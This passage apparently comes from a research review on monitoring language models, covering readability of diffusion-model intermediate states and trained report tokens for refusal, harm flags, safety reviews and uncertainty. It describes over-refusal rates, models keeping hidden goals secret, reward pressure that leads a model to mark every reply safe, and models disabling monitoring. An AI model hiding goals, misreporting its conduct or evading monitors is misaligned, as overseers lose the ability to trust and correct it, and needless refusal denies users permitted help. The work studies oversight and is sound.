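This passage carries all the work on the current canvas from one step to the next. The model can still attend to the prompt at every step, so not all the information it uses has to go through this passage.

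The researchers first calculated the model's opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation between points that a person can read. The table gives upper bounds.

| Model | Assumption about the states between steps | Opaque serial depth | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | Not applicable | 21,235 | 1.0 |
| DiffusionGemma | Readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma | Unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |

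The figure of 28.6 assumes 48 steps, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would reduce the figure to about a third. The comparison still depends mainly on whether the vectors are readable.

To test this, the researchers removed most of the information from the vectors. They kept the probabilities above 3% and spread the rest evenly over all the other tokens. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 60%, "dog" 30% and "fox" 6%, the altered vector keeps those three values but loses any pattern in how the remaining 4% was divided among thousands of other tokens. Performance on coding, mathematics and science benchmarks didn't fall. Keeping the eight most likely tokens at each position worked equally well.

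This intervention shows that the model can do without the discarded information, at least on average in these tests, but not that the remaining tokens make sense to a reader. To test that, the researchers ran the model on 800 user prompts and compared the candidates at each step with the finished text. They counted a candidate as explained if it matched the final token at the same position or within ten positions, or was similar in meaning to one of those tokens. With the 3% threshold, more than 85% of candidates were explained even in the first steps.

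Most of the intermediate state therefore seems to consist of guesses about the coming text. But the criteria are generous, because a candidate can match any of up to 21 final tokens, and common words will sometimes match by chance. The unexplained candidates could also be the ones that matter most for oversight. Keeping eight tokens at every position left many more candidates unexplained in later steps, when the model was often almost certain of one token and the other seven were mostly noise.

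The finished text can also omit a token that the model needed while generating it. In one test, the model had to continue a number sequence in which each term depended on earlier ones, but write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to work out later terms, and then replaced it with "Gold". An overseer would have to save the intermediate canvases to see this.

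DiffusionGemma did about as well as Gemma 4 on tests of how well a monitor can infer from a model's written output what influenced it. But most of its replies covered several canvases, which the model writes in order like an ordinary language model, so the result is weaker evidence about reasoning within a single canvas. Engels and colleagues warn that their findings may depend on how Google trained this model, and that extensive training on final outcomes alone could make the intermediate vectors harder to read.

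## Tokens trained to report a judgement

A restricted mask can force information through a token without making it readable there. A developer can instead fix the token's meaning in advance by reserving a vocabulary entry for a judgement, such as "this text is harmful", and training the model to produce it when the judgement applies. The overseer then reads the token, or its probability, without a separate probe.

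The table compares five tokens of this kind.

| Token | Where it goes | What decides the training label | How it is used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal token | Start of the reply | Whether the example reply is a refusal | The system writes it if its probability passes a threshold |
| Red flag token | Anywhere in a harmful reply | Whether the example comes from a harmful set | The provider monitors its probability |
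| Harmfulness tag | Random points in unsafe text | A safety score for the text | The system avoids continuations that make it likely |
| "Safe" trigger | Between reasoning and answer | Whether the request comes from a risky set | The model writes it or leaves it out |
| "I don't know" token | In place of the next word | Whether the model's own best guess is wrong | It competes with ordinary words |

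Only the last label depends on the model's own predictions. The others come from a dataset or a classifier, so the model could learn to reproduce them without reporting its own judgement.

### Refusal tokens and a worked threshold

In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on ordinary conversations, about 10,000 refusals and about 1,000 "contrast" examples, which resemble requests the model should refuse but deserve an answer. Each reply began with a refuse token or a respond token. Another version had five refuse tokens for different categories, such as unsafe requests, incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as a person.

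If the refuse token has a probability of 0.15 at the start of a reply, ordinary sampling chooses it 15% of the time. The system always writes it with a threshold of 0.1 and never with a threshold of 0.5.

The test set has 1,000 requests that the model should refuse and 379 that it should answer. Jain and colleagues report the false refusal rate and the F1 score, which is

F1 = 2 × correct refusals ÷ (2 × correct refusals + false refusals + missed refusals).

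With a single refuse token and a threshold of 0.1, the false refusal rate was 22.8% (86 requests) and F1 was 0.938, which implies about 959 correct refusals. The same calculation for ordinary sampling gives the remaining values in the table.

| Rule | Correct refusals out of 1,000 | False refusals out of 379 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 931 | 50 |
| Refuse if the probability exceeds 0.1 | 959 | 86 |

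The threshold adds 28 correct refusals and 36 false ones. The ratio of false to correct refusals would be higher if few requests called for refusal. If 1 in 100 did, the same threshold applied to 10,000 requests would add 3 correct refusals and about 940 false ones. That assumes every harmless request is as borderline as the contrast examples, so ordinary use should produce far fewer false refusals.

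Category tokens allow finer control over refusals. Jain and colleagues applied the 0.1 threshold only to the two categories that the model refused least often. Correct refusals rose from 85.2% to 90.1% in one and from 85.6% to 93.6% in the other, while false refusals rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. They chose the thresholds using the test questions, so the gain may be smaller on new questions. Steering the hidden state seems less selective, since *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found that steering along the direction for any category produced a similar trade-off between correct and excessive refusals.

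The reply doesn't always match the token. After a refuse token, the model refused 1,019 times and answered 29 times, often after a disclaimer. After a respond token, it answered 277 times and refused 46 times. This agreement overstates how well the token reports an existing decision, because writing the token also helps cause the refusal. The rest of the reply can attend to the token, and training has paired it with refusals. To test the token purely as a report, researchers could record its probability, leave it out and check whether the model refuses anyway.

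### Flagging harm during a reply

A token at the start of a reply can't respond to harm that appears later. Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, trained three small models to produce a red flag token at any point in a harmful reply. They used a standard set of harmful prompts with 32 harmful replies to each, and 5,000 ordinary instructions. The training loss has three parts, each with its own weight:

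loss = penalty for low flag probability in harmful replies + change in the text after the flag + change in replies to harmless prompts.

The second and third parts keep the model's text close to what it would have written without the training. Half of the examples also used a restricted mask that made later tokens access the earlier text through the flag. In normal use, later tokens can still attend to that text directly.

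The provider can check the flag's probability at every position without waiting for the model to write it. The threshold was 0.001 for the Llama and Phi models and 0.01 for Mistral. At a probability of 0.001, the model would write the flag only about once in a thousand samples, so the probability is a more useful report than the written token.

In tests on 159 harmful prompts, either a refusal or a flag counted as a successful defence. The defence stopped nearly all attacks in which the attacker wrote the start of the model's reply or sampled up to 16 replies to find a harmful one. The false-alarm tests used 159 harmless prompts, 40 of them worded much like the harmful ones. When an attacker had first fine-tuned the Llama model to comply, lowering the threshold for a flag caught more harmful replies but also flagged more harmless prompts. This trade-off was clearly worse for a flag trained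 only at the start of the reply.

*Safety Pretraining* (2025) introduces a similar tag much earlier in a model's development. It inserts the tag at random positions in unsafe passages, so that the tags amount to 5% of the passage's length, and never inserts it in safe ones. During generation, a search procedure avoids continuations likely to produce the tag.

### A safety check between reasoning and answer

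A reasoning model can take its reasoning into account in a report if it makes the report just before answering. Miao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive and Explicit &lt;safe&gt;*, first tested whether models could recognise risks they had missed. They took requests that two models had answered unsafely, showed each model the request and its own reasoning again, and asked for a safety review. The models identified the risk in 45% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark.

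The researchers then trained four models to carry out this review unprompted. The training set had 10,000 ordinary requests, 10,000 harmful ones and 10,000 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass safety training. Each model wrote its own training examples. For harmful requests and jailbreaks, a short review and guidance for the answer came after the reasoning, inside a pair of "safe" tags. Ordinary examples had no tags, so the opening tag works as a yes-or-no judgement on whether the request needs a check, with no numerical threshold.

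A second stage used 20,000 more jailbreaks and rewarded safe answers and thorough reviews. The table gives averages over all four models and the benchmarks of each type.

| Model | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | Unsafe answers to jailbreaks | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.2% | 27.2% | 3.5% |
| After the first stage | 5.7% | 11.7% | 4.2% |
| After both stages | 3.6% | 7.8% | 3.6% |

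The trained models opened a review for nearly all risky requests and almost no ordinary ones. They sometimes opened one for a harmless request that sounded dangerous, which added some text, but they usually still answered it.

The training examples also contained safer answers, so the improvement doesn't show how much the tag or the review contributes. Researchers could test this by deleting the review before the model answers and checking whether the answer becomes unsafe.

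### Tokens for uncertainty

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, trained a token for uncertainty without human labels. They continued training existing models on ordinary text, and whenever a model's most likely next token was wrong, they moved part of the training target from the correct token to the "I don't know" token:

share moved = 0.5 × (1 − probability of correct token ÷ highest probability of any token).

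Suppose a model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "Germany" at 60% and "France" at 30%. The share of the target moved to the "I don't know" token is 0.5 × (1 − 0.3/0.6) = 0.25, which leaves 75% on "France". If "France" is the most likely token, the target stays entirely on "France", and an extra penalty discourages the model from giving "I don't know" any probability.

The table shows what the published results for Mistral 7B imply about its answers to two sets of factual questions. The original model always answered.

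| Questions | Correct before | Correct after | Wrong before | Wrong after | Declined after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 52.0% | 52.0% | 48.0% | 19.7% | 28.3% |
| PopQA | 35.5% | 20.5% | 64.5% | 5.7% | 73.8% |

On TriviaQA, the token removed more than half of the wrong answers with no net loss of correct ones. On PopQA, it removed most of the wrong answers, but the share of correct answers fell by 15 points.

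Part of this benefit is available without a new token. The researchers sampled several answers from the original model and accepted one only if more than half agreed in meaning. This gave about the same share of correct answers, but the answers it accepted were right less often than with the token (68.5% compared with 72.5% on TriviaQA, and 68.7% compared with 78.1% on PopQA).

In *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2024) trained models to express how confident they are that their answers are correct. A system can use this confidence score to decline a question or send it to another expert. The score worked better for both purposes than the model's stated confidence or ordinary token probabilities.

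### What one token can carry

A written token can distinguish only as many cases as there are tokens to choose from:

maximum information in bits = log₂(number of possible tokens).

A yes-or-no token carries at most 1 bit. A token chosen from five refusal categories and a respond token carries at most log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, and one chosen freely from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most about 17 bits. A token reaches these limits only when every choice is equally likely. A flag that appears in 1% of replies conveys about 0.08 bits on average.

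The hidden state at the same position takes up far more, 65,536 bits in the earlier example. Counting active features gives a more cautious comparison. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses sparse autoencoders with about 131,000 features for each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Naming one of these features takes about 17 bits. If 50 were active at once, specifying which 50 would take about 636 bits, and recording how strongly each was active would take more.

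One bit may be enough to decide whether to stop a reply, but it can't show what kind of harm the model has detected or what it plans to do next.

The token's probability can carry more information than the written token. If an overseer can reliably distinguish eight levels of probability, each reading carries up to 3 bits. The model calculates this probability from the scores of all vocabulary entries, and each score is the product of the final hidden state and that entry's learned weights. A red flag token's score is therefore a linear probe on the last layer, and it can make the same kinds of error as other probes. Unlike fitting a typical probe, training the token also changes the earlier layers, which can make the relevant information easier to read from the last layer.

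### Does the report follow the state or the labels?

A model could learn to produce a red flag token in response to wording typical of harmful datasets. The token would then do well on new prompts from the same sources, even if it didn't reflect anything else the model had computed about the request.

One test of a report token is to compare it with an independent probe. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) makes a similar comparison for written reasoning. Monitors read the reasoning so far, a linear probe reads the hidden state at the last token of that reasoning, and both predict whether the model's continuation will be unsafe. Training made the relevant information easier to find in both the reasoning and the hidden state. For a report token, the most useful cases would be those where the token and the probe disagree. If the token's probability is low even though the probe detects harm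 and the model goes on to write something harmful, the report is missing information that the hidden state contains.

Agreement between the token and the probe is weaker evidence, because both may be responding to the same words in the prompt. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tests this explanation for earlier results. Earlier studies had calculated labels from a model's hidden states, given the model some labelled examples, and found that it could predict the labels for new inputs. Simple classifiers trained on the words' starting vectors, before any layer had processed them, did as well as the model or better. When the labels came from a direction in the hidden states that was unrelated to the text's meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label. A fair test of a report token therefore also needs a comparison with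 a classifier trained only on the input.

Changing the hidden state while keeping the input fixed avoids this problem. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to report whether someone had added a vector for a concept, such as "London", to their hidden states. They used 500 concepts in training and 121 others in testing. The best model, Qwen2.5-32B, detected 95.5% of the added vectors, up from 7.9% before training, and named the right concept for 71.2%. It gave no false alarms on unaltered states. Reports can therefore reflect a change in the hidden state that does not appear in the text.

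But the models learned a narrow ability. In Gemma 2 9B, the detection rate stayed between 64% and 96% when the researchers calculated the concept vectors by other methods that gave similar directions. It fell to 9% or less when the directions were very different. Similarly, a report token could work for the kinds of harm in its training data but fail for harm that the model represents differently.

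As another control, Singh and colleagues used wording alone to push four open models towards a concept, without editing their hidden states. The models often reported that someone had altered their states, even when the instructions explained the difference between prompting and altering states. None of these models had special training for the task, but the result shows why a correct report of a change might reflect only that something is unusual.

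To apply the patching test to a red flag token, researchers could copy middle-layer states from a harmful run into a harmless one and measure both the flag's probability and the reply. If the reply became harmful but the flag's probability didn't rise, the flag would not reflect something that drives behaviour. Xhonneux and colleagues ran a related experiment, an attack that removes the refusal direction throughout the network. The flag still worked in Llama, so it doesn't depend entirely on that direction in that model, but the attack succeeded in Mistral and Phi.

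### Admissions outside the training set

Reports can also be tested on cases unlike their training data. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In half of them the model gave a false answer to a factual question, and in all of them it then said truthfully whether its answer had been right. They then gave the model long tasks with a second goal, such as sharing a user's location, and told it to keep that goal secret. When they later asked about hidden goals, the model's answers identified them with an F1 score of 0.98, compared with 0 before training. False admissions occurred in at most 1% of cases.

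The same study directly tested whether labels should match the facts or the model's beliefs, using difficult questions that the model consistently got wrong, so the two conflicted. Training the model to admit errors according to the correct answers almost eliminated the effect on hidden goals. Training it according to the answers it apparently believed restored much of the effect. Factually correct labels can therefore teach a model to contradict its own beliefs, which seems to undermine honest reporting elsewhere.

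This shows that honesty about one subject can carry over to another, but it doesn't show that the model was reading its hidden states. The hidden goal was written in its prompt. When given transcripts from the original GPT-4.1, the retrained model detected the goals almost as well, so much of the information must have come from the text.

Li, Guo and colleagues tested whether a model can explain its own computation better than another model can. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict how activation patching would affect its output, and trained Llama 3.1 8B to predict the same results for Qwen. Qwen was exactly right 64.0% of the time and Llama 54.1%, compared with 5.0% for Qwen before training. When the task was to predict the effect of removing a hint from a question, the scores were 83.4%, 58.1% and 8.9%, respectively. Qwen's advantage suggests that a model can learn to use information about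 itself that is harder for another model to use, though Llama also achieved most of the improvement over untrained Qwen.

Other evidence is less favourable. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature, a setting for how random their output is, than at predicting other models'. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their behaviour, and the skill carried over to new kinds of prompt. The paper doesn't treat this as evidence that the models can inspect their own states, since a model could also succeed by learning general patterns in how prompts affect replies.

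Karvonen and colleagues also found that methods for reading hidden states, including natural language autoencoders, didn't help another AI predict these effects. So an independent readout may not be able to confirm a report about why a model acted, even if it can check a simpler report, such as whether a request is harmful.

### When training rewards a favourable report

An accurate report may become inaccurate if further training rewards what it contains. Suppose a model earns 1 point when a grader judges its reply safe and 0.2 points whenever it marks a reply as safe. The model writes unsafe replies 30% of the time and always marks them correctly, so its average reward is 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84. If it marks every reply as safe instead, the average rises to 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.90. The overseer would see reported problems fall from 30% to zero, although the model would still write unsafe replies just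 as often.

The model could gain the same 0.06 by lowering its rate of unsafe replies by five percentage points, but that may require changes across many kinds of request, and changing one token is often easier to learn. Even if the reward has no term for the token, training will favour reassurance if graders give higher scores to replies that come with a reassuring report.

The second stage of the "safe" trigger has a similar weakness, although it rewards a warning rather than a claim of good behaviour. Miao and colleagues rank the outcomes from best to worst as a safe answer with a review, a safe answer without one, an unsafe answer with a review, and an unsafe answer without one. A model that still gives an unsafe answer therefore gets a higher reward if it adds a review. Safe answers get the highest rewards, and behaviour improved on average. But in Qwen3-32B, the share of unsafe answers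 on one set of jailbreaks hardly changed in this stage, from 27.15% to 27.10%.

The "I don't know" token can also become uninformative through overuse. In experiments without safeguards such as the penalty for false alarms, the model learned to put most of its probability on the new token whether or not it knew the answer.

Monitoring through self-reports also depends on how readily a model makes them. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models less likely to report their own misbehaviour disabled monitoring more often.

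### Training the report separately

A developer can reduce this pressure by rewarding the report only for accuracy. One suitable penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the report assigned to the actual outcome. If 30% of replies are unsafe, always reporting a 30% risk gives an average penalty of 0.61, while always reporting a reassuring 1% gives 1.39. The model gets the lowest average penalty by reporting each reply's true risk, as long as the labels are right. If the grader regularly misses some kind of harm, the model will learn to miss it too.

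*Spilling the Beans* provides evidence that training can change a model's reports without changing its behaviour. After the training on admissions, the model completed its hidden goals about as often as before and was no easier for an outside monitor to catch. The red flag training is also designed to leave the surrounding text unchanged, and the researchers could store its effect in a small set of extra weights that a provider can apply to an existing model.

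Shared weights make complete separation difficult, however. The training on admissions reduced how often GPT-4.1 followed its system prompt over a conflicting user request, from 72% to 61%. In *Steering Awareness*, training Qwen2.5-32B to report changes to its hidden states raised its compliance with harmful requests from 1% to 23%, even when nobody had altered those states. Learning to report these changes also didn't help models resist them. In all five models tested on factual questions, steering towards a wrong answer succeeded more often after the training.

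A developer can avoid these side effects by leaving the working model unchanged and training a copy to report on the working model's transcripts. Li, Phuong and Tan tested this with GPT-4.1. The copy was only slightly worse at detecting hidden goals, but it recovered fewer details and was easier to mislead with a false cover story. The copy also reads the transcript afresh, so it reports its own interpretation of the text, which may differ from the state of the model that did the work.
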